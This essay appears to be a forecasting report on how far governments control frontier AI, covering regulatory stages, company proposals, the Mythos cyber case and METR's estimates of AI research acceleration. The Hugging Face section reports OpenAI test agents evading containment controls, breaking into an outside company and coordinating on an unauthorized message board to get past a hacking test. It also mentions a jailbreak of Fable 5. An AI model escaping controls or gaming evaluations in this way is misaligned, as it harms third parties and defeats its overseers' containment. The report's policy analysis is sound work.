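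For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, where necessary, request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall it. Although the Act uses the word "request", a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Having this power is enough for stage 4, even if the Commission never uses it.

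The power applies only to the European market. An American developer can withdraw a model from Europe, keep selling it elsewhere and start training the next one. The EU's stage 4 therefore gives less control over frontier development than the same stage would in the United States.

The United Kingdom has no frontier AI bill. On May 21, 2024, it and South Korea published the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The companies undertook to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with their developers, but the government cannot act on the results.

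### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

On November 30, 2026, the heads of the two companies published proposals within hours of each other. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law with five elements. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets them out in more detail, and they would take the United States to stages 3 and 4:

- risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally, as well as reports of serious incidents;
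- compulsory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, with regulators able to block a training run, a release or an internal use;
- outside evaluators inside every frontier company, with access like an employee's, on the pattern of bank supervision;
- a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a company may use a much more capable model to build its successors, except for safety work;
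- a bar on training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match.

Amodei mainly argues that one careless company could endanger everybody, even if the others behave well. He wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine. He also accepts that a company that holds back voluntarily loses ground to its rivals. Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and in remarks quoted by The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* he called this delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a law required such a delay, a company would know that its rivals had to wait too.

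The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of this but doubts that the testing would constrain companies. The major laboratories already test their models, and a company that wants to can satisfy only the letter of a reporting rule. Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept another as its real policy. Amodei's answer is to give regulators the power to block a model, but his essay doesn't propose specific thresholds for using it. He would leave those to a qualified agency such as CAISSI, which could hardly set them at its present size.

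In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman instead proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

They would measure capability largely by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check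 OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code.

The essay gives government no particular role. It assigns nobody to verify the limits or punish a developer that exceeds them, so an agreement of this sort would belong in stage 2 at most. But in September, according to Reporter.gr's *AI-Υπέρ της επιβράδυνσης και ο Άλτμαν*, Altman said he would welcome a federal framework with uniform safety requirements for the most advanced models. Anthropic had asked for a power to halt training, whereas OpenAI had asked for common standards and left open who would enforce them.

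### The case against binding rules

Trump objects that a slowdown would put the American lead over China at risk. In its strongest form, this argument applies even if AI is dangerous. If China kept going while the United States waited, the world would face the same dangers a few months later, with China in the lead. American law cannot bind Chinese laboratories, and the incident channel gives neither country a way to check what the other is training.

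Amodei agrees that it is essential for authoritarian states not to develop powerful AI first. But he argues that the United States can slow China by other means, chiefly by denying it chips, and has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. The administration's own record on chips weakens its position. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. Still, Amodei's argument works only for short delays, since the United States might keep its lead through a sixty-day delay but would lose any lead during an open-ended halt.

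A second objection is about motive. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was spreading fear to obtain rules that would favor it over competitors. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that the company's leaders sincerely believed what they said, but a sincere proposal can still protect whoever makes it. A better answer to the objection is that Amodei's law would apply to frontier companies and exempt smaller ones, so it would burden Anthropic and its nearest rivals first. It would apply to a smaller company only once that company reached the frontier, though that is also when the company would become a threat to Anthropic.

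Adam Thierer opposes state ownership in particular, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. Competition, on his account, is how an economy finds out which ideas work. Once the government owns part of the industry, officials have to decide which firms deserve support and which technical approaches to pursue, and they will decide on political grounds. Thierer counts equity stakes and profit-sharing as "soft" nationalization, a wider use of the term than state control of key decisions. His targets include preliminary talks between administration officials and AI companies about federal shareholdings, and Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for the public to own half of the big AI companies. (A stake of exactly 50% would fall one vote short of stage 6.)

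This is a good argument about which products to build, but it is weaker on disasters, because competition rewards companies for pleasing customers, and the victims of a catastrophe may never have been customers. The Common Dreams commentary argues that limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, is tolerable because insurance and the courts can compensate the people a company harms. Nobody can compensate for a catastrophe on the scale that AI companies themselves describe, so the state has to act beforehand, through licenses and a power to halt. Thierer prefers broad-based taxes and rules that apply to everyone, which would deal with ordinary harms but not a catastrophe on that scale.

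The commentary called on Congress to delay Anthropic's initial public offering until a licensing law was in place. It warned that ordinary investors would soon have a financial reason to oppose any pause, and that about 80% of Anthropic's reported $518 billion in computing commitments could not be cancelled. Anthropic went public in mid-November with no such law in place. If the warning is right, binding rules have since become harder to pass.

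### The case for seizure

The national security journalist Spencer Ackerman goes furthest. His *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) calls for the government to use the Defense Production Act to take over the AI companies without paying their owners. He sees this as a question of sovereignty. If the companies' own researchers think their products might kill everyone, he argues, the public should decide whether to take that risk, and regulation would leave the decision with the people already taking it. He also argues that buying the companies out, as France did with the firms it nationalized in the 1980s, would reward them for creating the danger.

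Ackerman objects in particular to a bill Anthropic has promoted that would let regulators block a model that threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. He treats this as permission to kill up to 50 people. That is unfair, because a threshold for emergency powers doesn't make smaller harms lawful, and Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harms they cause through carelessness.

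The legal route is also much narrower than Ackerman suggests. The Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property, and Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. The act still lets the president put federal orders first and allocate materials, which could support stage 5 but hardly stage 6. Nationalization also poses a political difficulty, because Ackerman distrusts the security state that AI companies are joining, and nationalization would hand their models to it.

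### The highest stage each government had reached

The dates below follow the tests for the six stages.

| Government | Highest stage reached | Date | Doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Stage 3, since repealed; only stage 2 remains in force | Stage 3 from late January 2024 to January 20, 2025; latest stage 2 accord September 29, 2026 | The Fable 5 restriction is stage 4 if officials had a legal power to impose it |
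| China | Stage 4, for services offered to the public | August 15, 2023 | Steering through computing power and guidance may be stage 5, but no decision can be dated |
| European Union | Stage 4, for models on the EU market | August 2, 2026 | Stage 3 duties began on August 2, 2025, a year before the Commission could fine developers |
| United Kingdom | Stage 2 | May 21, 2024 | Ministers can block some purchases of AI companies on security grounds, but this gives them no say over training or release |

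## Which capabilities and incidents bring governments in

The United States will probably need a trigger to move beyond voluntary arrangements, and a forecaster has to decide which trigger to predict. AI that could threaten the state may be too late a choice, because Congress may have acted years before it arrives, and a laboratory's test score may never come to any official's attention.

Published thresholds are of only limited help in predicting what will bring governments in, because most of them exist for another purpose. A legal threshold determines which models a rule covers, and a company's own threshold determines which safeguards it applies. A model crossing either kind of threshold does not necessarily make officials want a rule.

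### What the published thresholds measure

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest to measure. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters would reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in Biden's 2023 order after about 17 trillion tokens, and the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ after about 1.7 trillion. A developer can calculate this before training starts, which makes it convenient for a reporting rule.

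Training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. Better training methods get more ability out of the same number of operations, and the figure leaves out the computing that a finished model uses when it reasons at length or when hundreds of copies work together. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to an internal research model that was comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, and was running with reduced safeguards. A compute threshold would probably have put the two models in the same category.

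The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines its "Critical" cyber level directly by what a model can do. A model reaches the level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from a general instruction. Testers give the model hacking exercises and simulated networks to break into, and OpenAI judges the results itself. The level doesn't account for how widely the developer shares the model or whether defenders might repair a flaw before anyone exploits it.

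Anthropic's 2025 policy had two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower level if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training make and use such weapons, and the higher level if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state program. Testers can compare novices who have the model with novices who have only the internet. They can't let anyone finish a weapon, so they have to infer whether the last steps would have worked. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the lower level, so in May 2025 it applied that level's safeguards, but no federal restriction followed.

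Military usefulness has no agreed threshold. The nearest thing to a measure is whether the armed forces allow a model on classified networks and whether they could replace it. Tsiphorah Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, reports that in July 2025 Anthropic became the first frontier company authorized to run its models on classified US networks. That was nine months before it announced Mythos, so military demand can get the state involved before any frightening capability appears. But military demand is little guide to accidents or misuse by others, and much of it is secret.

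### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the decision to concern that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic approved access for eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organizations.

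*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Mythos tried to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. It succeeded 181 times, while Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos one evening for a way to take over a machine remotely and had a working attack by morning. Anthropic had not trained Mythos specifically for this. The skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, so another capability that prompts governments to act could also emerge without anyone aiming for it.

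Outsiders could check little of this at the time, because more than 99% of the flaws had not yet been fixed and Anthropic could not responsibly describe them. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and found Mythos better than earlier models but unable to attack well-defended networks reliably, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* found that cybersecurity experts took the model seriously, though some doubted the most alarming claims.

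American officials acted before the experts agreed. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest US banks to an urgent meeting about the risk, as Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported. Canada's central bank met the country's major lenders three days later. The American response was less sudden than it looked, since Anthropic had already been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials.

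Accounts also differ on who was holding the model back. Anthropic presented the decision as its own, but Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said the company had agreed to wait "until our officials have figured everything out."

The June order on voluntary testing came eight weeks after the announcement. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that Mythos led the administration to speed up work on AI policy that it had already begun. Officials acted partly out of caution, but they also wanted federal agencies to be able to use Mythos to test their own networks.

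Politics determined the order's terms. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report that the May version collapsed after a few last-minute calls, about three hours before Trump was due to sign it. David Sacks, by then outside the White House, had objected to a 90-day review period, and the final order allowed 30 days. Some people involved wanted to make the review compulsory, but Sacks secured a voluntary one, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Mythos helps explain why an order about cyber risk appeared that spring, but not why it was so mild, since the same model could have justified a compulsory 90-day review.

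The order did give the government its own capability threshold. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency had 60 days to devise classified tests and decide how much hacking ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". Forecasters can't see the threshold, though officials can.

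The government reacted much more strongly ten days after the order. On June 12 it directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, and the company had to disable both models worldwide, according to the Washington Examiner commentary *America’s AI edge is trust. China is betting we’ll squander it* (2026). Fried describes the measure as a temporary export control. The directive's inclusion of foreigners inside the United States fits that description, because American export law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export. If Fried is right, officials were using a legal power and the restriction would count as stage 4.

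Officials had known since April what Mythos-class models could do, and on June 2 Anthropic offered access to about 150 more organizations after working closely with the government. The new fact in June was the reported jailbreak of the public version, Fable 5. Officials seem to have tolerated the capability while Anthropic chose who could use it, and restricted it when they thought the wrong people might get it.

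### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models behind controls meant to keep them off the internet. The models got around the controls, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. About 700 AI agents (copies of models working on their own) attacked the company over six days in July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Some 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board while trying to work out how to get past a hacking test. The figures come from METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems.

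OpenAI (2026) published an account on July 21, and a technical report followed on August 26. On September 15 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to create a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems. In their letter, they cited "rogue AI agent swarms" and called industry-led evaluations insufficient (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

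The attack gave the senators an argument, but they had introduced the bill in 2025. Their letter came eight weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and only about a week after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that AI could threaten human existence. Solender links those warnings to several new bipartisan efforts and to renewed interest in older ones, including a bill to require a human-operated "kill switch". 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit concerned about AI risk, believes the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did more than anything else to build support in Congress. That is an advocate's impression, and nobody has separated the effects of the two events.

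Resistance was also strong. House Speaker Mike Johnson indicated that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess, and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. The attack had produced pressure and publicity for existing bills, but no new law.

The weeks before the attack are a better check on whether capability alone prompts the government to act. On June 27 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. Staff decided the test could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. The agents probably did not become much more capable over the next few weeks, but by the end of July they had attacked an outside company and OpenAI had admitted it.

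Both 2026 cases are also a biased sample, since people remember them because governments reacted. Other warnings, including those about GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4, led to much less. OpenAI temporarily withheld GPT-2 as too dangerous in 2019, and no federal controls followed. A dangerous capability, or a developer's claim of one, is therefore weak evidence that a government is about to act. Action is more likely when officials can also identify who is exposed, as they could with the banks.

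### Four triggers for deeper state control

The Cairo Review names four triggers that could move Washington towards operational integration or beyond. They are therefore more relevant to stages 5 and 6 than to a disclosure law, though some could lead to either.

Governments might step in when a model crosses a widely recognized threshold in cyber attack, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning, especially if its developer admits that general release is unsafe. The article treats Mythos as an early case. But the Treasury acted before such a threshold was widely recognized, so it may be enough for a few senior officials to believe that a model has crossed one.

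The government might also learn too late about a training run, a jump in ability or a deployment, or be unable to evaluate it independently. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* points out that the leading laboratories understand their technology better than regulators do, so a breakthrough could catch governments unprepared. The Hugging Face attack shows how much outsiders depend on the developer. OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to study only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so their 91-page analysis left out the June warning. A government can't react to a gap in its knowledge until someone reveals it, so forecasters need to estimate when that will happen.

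Military dependence is the third trigger. If frontier models become central to cyber operations, targeting support or strategic warning, The Cairo Review expects the state to demand assured access and the right to override the supplier. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that dependence is most likely to lead to compulsion when the armed forces need one particular company and that company refuses. In March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to take Anthropic out of military workflows, and the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk, which the company challenged in court. Officials probably would not have done this to a supplier they thought irreplaceable. Dependence builds up gradually, so it is hard to date.

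The last trigger is a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough or evidence that a rival has put frontier models to military use in a way that threatens the American advantage. Five of the eleven participants in Anderson-Samways and Delaney's workshop thought the government would be more likely to compel a company to build advanced AI if a military adversary developed very advanced capabilities. But Trump already cites competition with China as a reason not to slow down, so a Chinese breakthrough could make stage 5 more likely and stage 4 less likely.

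Beijing has its own list of likely triggers, according to The Cairo Review:

- a laboratory that becomes indispensable and resists state guidance;
- a serious safety or political incident, including politically sensitive information that spreads beyond the regulators' control;
- a war or acute crisis, for instance over Taiwan;
- an American laboratory that crosses a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms with other priorities;
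- loss of control over computing power, for instance through offshore clusters.

The article considers the American breakthrough perhaps the most important trigger. A single result in California could therefore prompt both governments to act, so forecasts for the two countries should not treat their triggers as independent.

### The threshold that officials may miss

The Cairo Review includes autonomous research in its first trigger, but the workshop's participants gave a reason to doubt that officials would notice it. Anderson-Samways and Delaney concluded that their threshold, tenfold faster AI research, would attract less attention than one for chemical or biological weapons. One participant expected laboratories to "easily break it without any government attention." The tally for this point includes only one participant, though several thought the government might care more about later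 thresholds, closer to superintelligence.

The argument is stronger than the tally suggests. Faster research has no immediate victims, and it happens inside a company. In principle, researchers could measure it by comparing teams that work for ten weeks without modern AI with teams that work for one week with it. Anderson-Samways and Delaney accept that nobody may ever run this test, in which case a panel of experts would have to judge. This threshold may matter more than any other, because a company that does ten years of research in one year could soon produce models that pass the cyber and biological thresholds too. Officials who had missed the faster research would then be reacting to its consequences.

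Another participant thought the government would probably be well aware of progress inside American companies, and so was unlikely to be surprised. Later, in June 2026, Anthropic published an essay on models coming closer to improving themselves without human help, and in November Amodei proposed slowing that process by law. So officials have at least heard of the possibility. They still depend on the companies to tell them when it happens, and a president who considers such warnings a hoax can ignore them.

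### Choosing a trigger

The date of a trigger is worth forecasting if officials can see the trigger, attribute it to AI, and respond using a power the state already holds. Bessent and Powell could call in the bankers because their institutions supervise banks, and in June the government could apparently use export controls. No agency is known to have had a comparable power over OpenAI's internal tests.

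This rule rests on a few episodes under one president, so a forecaster should use it to rank triggers, not to predict that a government will act. Existing powers also matter less for legislation, since Congress can create new ones. No agency had a power it could use in response to Coxon's resignation, yet the resignation seems to have influenced legislators.

Three candidates compare as follows.

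| Candidate | Visible to officials? | Attributable to AI? | Relevant to an existing power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents interrupt a service that ordinary people use | Yes, at once | Probably, if the victim or the developer has good records | Yes, such as bank supervision, or export controls on the model |
| A developer finds that its model has passed a biological threshold | Only if the company reports it | Yes | Partly, through export controls |
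| AI makes AI research ten times faster | Only if the company reports it | Uncertain, because more staff and chips also speed up research | Weakly, since the Defense Production Act can support a reporting duty but no agency supervises internal research |

A cyber incident is the event most likely to bring governments in. 80,000 Hours puts it at the low end of the "warning shots" it can imagine, and guesses that only an event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack would change Trump's mind or produce a majority large enough to override his veto. An attack that interrupted a payment system or hospital network might qualify, because it would harm voters rather than another AI company.

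A finding that a model poses a biological risk is less likely to bring governments in than the danger might suggest, as the quiet response to Claude Opus 4 showed. An actual outbreak would draw wide attention, but investigators might need months to establish that a model had contributed to it. Forecasters should therefore estimate the effects of a finding and an outbreak separately.

Tenfold faster research may be the most important of the three events, but it is a poor trigger to forecast from because officials might not learn of it for some time. Adding a government's usual delay to the date it happens would therefore give too early a forecast. It is better to treat it as something that brings the cyber and biological dates forward. A law requiring companies to report how they use their models internally would change this, because officials would then learn of the acceleration. The probability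 that a government gains the power to block training therefore depends partly on whether such a law comes first.

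## When the capabilities may arrive

To predict when a trigger will occur, a forecaster has to estimate when AI will be able to cause it. AI already has some of the necessary abilities. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were able to break into another company. The most disputed date is when AI systems will do the work of improving AI, known as automated AI research, and this date also affects the others. Forecasters estimate it by extending past trends, measuring how much AI already speeds up its own development, or asking experts. Their estimates range from early 2027 to the middle of the century, although they aren't all predicting the same thing.

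### Extending the trend in task length

The best-known trend is METR's time horizon. Researchers time skilled people on a set of software tasks, then give the same tasks to an AI model. They fit a logistic curve to the results, which shows the model's chance of success falling as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the horizon as four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. When METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, it could only say that the horizon was at least 16 hours.

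If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, it follows the formula

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the time since then and D is the doubling time. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, takes the logarithm of the horizon before testing for acceleration. On that scale steady doubling is a straight line, and acceleration shows up as a bend.

Rearranging the formula gives the time until a model reaches any target H as t = D × log₂(H/H₀). A working month is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times Mythos's 16 hours, so a model needs 3.4 more doublings to reach it.

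| Doubling time | Basis | Wait from March 2026 | Month-long tasks arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024 | 10 months | January 2027 |
| 4 months | Later estimates made in 2026 | 13.5 months | May 2027 |
| 7 months | METR's trend for 2019–2025 | 24 months | March 2028 |

All three dates may be too late, because 16 hours is a lower bound on Mythos's horizon. If the true horizon was 32 hours, each date would come one doubling time earlier.

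They may also be too early, because the doubling time may not stay constant. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year (a doubling time of 3.6 months), up from about threefold a year before 2024, but predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It expects this because companies have been expanding reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) from a small share of their computing budgets. Once it takes up a large share, it can't grow much faster than the budget does.

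METR's November report on Anthropic doesn't supply a new starting value, because its main result is a growth rate on a benchmark index. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, describes an attempt to convert index scores into time horizons. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark results into a single score, and among the models METR had measured, a gain of about five points corresponded to a doubling of the horizon. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the most powerful models can now complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If he means at a 50% success rate, a horizon of 35 hours in November 2026 is 2.3 doublings short of month-long tasks, which would arrive in August 2027 at a four-month doubling time. That is three months later than in the table, but it relies on a conversion rule that nobody has been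 able to check for tasks this long.

### Why long tasks are hard to measure

METR can measure a model's horizon only if its test includes tasks that the model usually fails. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Its estimated horizon was 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee points out. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, more than the whole extrapolation from 16 hours to a working month. METR could add harder tasks, but to confirm that a task takes a month, someone has to spend a month doing it.

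The choice of success rate matters just as much. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A logistic curve through both points, in the logarithm of task length, would put the 95% horizon at about two minutes. This extrapolates well beyond the reported points, but it shows how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises.

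In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success threshold does not address reliability, and that a graph about software is not evidence about general intelligence. His point about reliability holds for most office work. AI research can tolerate more failures, because a company can often run a task several times and keep the attempt that worked. With four independent attempts at 50% each, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, although this only helps if the company can tell which attempt succeeded.

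The starting horizon is shorter for a forecaster who wants 80% reliability. Naam puts Mythos's 80% horizon at about 4 hours, which is 5.4 doublings short of a working month. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach a working month in January 2028, eight months later than the 50% horizon would.

The tasks are also tidier than real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences: a computer can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. He adds that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, drawn from its researchers' peers. If those people were unusually slow or fast, every time horizon would be wrong by the same factor. This would shift the forecast dates but not the doubling time, so it would distort the forecast less than if models improved faster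 on the benchmark than at real work.

METR has tried a measure that suits open-ended research better. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human and an AI system achieve the same improvement. With smaller budgets, the AI system achieves more. METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, and each further 1% improvement had cost people about $2,500. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and the best result was an improvement of about 1.5%.

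At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, $3,300 would pay for 22 hours of a person's time. That is modest compared with talk of replacing researchers, but it is close to the time horizons the best models had reached on less messy tasks.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Public benchmarks lag behind companies' best models, because developers use their newest models internally before anyone else sees them. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR's staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and published their report on November 5. The blogger thezvi reproduces METR's summary of the information it had access to in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, records of how much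 more efficient Anthropic's methods had become, staff surveys and the amount of code merged. METR also interviewed about 15 staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

METR's central estimate is that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast. Team members disagreed among themselves, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

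The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR estimates that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had reported 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

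METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes roughly 80% of the current speed-up to AI, but is very uncertain about this estimate. Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, on the 80,000 Hours podcast, that timing is part of the evidence, because the acceleration began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it lasted. It still believes that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

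The staff's own estimates are far higher. In informal polls reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. A person who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for the same experiments to finish, and some of the extra work may not have been worth doing.

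Counting code is a less subjective measure, but it has similar problems. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implies each researcher's effective output more than doubled, if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Others at METR disagree with him. Even a correct figure for researchers' output would overstate how much the company's progress has sped up, because progress also depends on chips.

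The philosopher Toby Ord raised what Rodriguez considers the strongest objection to the doubling, which is that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump. Without that jump, the index shows progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the index was the main part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic hadn't redacted, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR also redid the analysis with other statistical methods and other sets of benchmarks and models, and nearly every version showed progress about twice as fast.

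The acceleration may also reflect Anthropic catching up with its rivals, which is easier than advancing the frontier. Naam believes this explains much of the public record. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration. METR mentions the catching-up explanation too, and accepts that growth in 2023–2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison.

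METR also lists reasons its estimate may be too low, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen again. The Swiss site uncutnews.ch reprints the list in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next twelve months. But its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work, and it is not confident in that conclusion.

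Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable motive, and METR was free to publish its conclusions. METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

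The redactions make the 80% share harder to check than the index figure of 1.9. The index figure comes with an interval and a method, and Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli was convinced after testing the acceleration on public data. The 80% share has no comparable public support, yet forecasters need it more, because if AI is causing the acceleration, better AI should increase it further, whereas a company that is catching up will slow down once it has caught up.

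### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold, which it calls dramatic acceleration, at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

METR had already criticized how Anthropic assessed this kind of risk. In a May review, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR judged that the staff survey the report cited was too small and too crudely framed to provide much evidence about the overall risk, and that its argument left out the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

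In its August risk report, Anthropic said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". According to Rodriguez, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 using Anthropic's private numbers. The confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the data can't distinguish 1.97 from 2. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed the threshold, though this was her own view and not a formal METR finding.

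The answer also depends on whether the threshold covers all of the acceleration or only the part that AI causes. If total progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase on a logarithmic scale, AI's contribution is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, which is short of two. With Ord's figure of 1.4 for the total, AI's contribution would be only 1.3.

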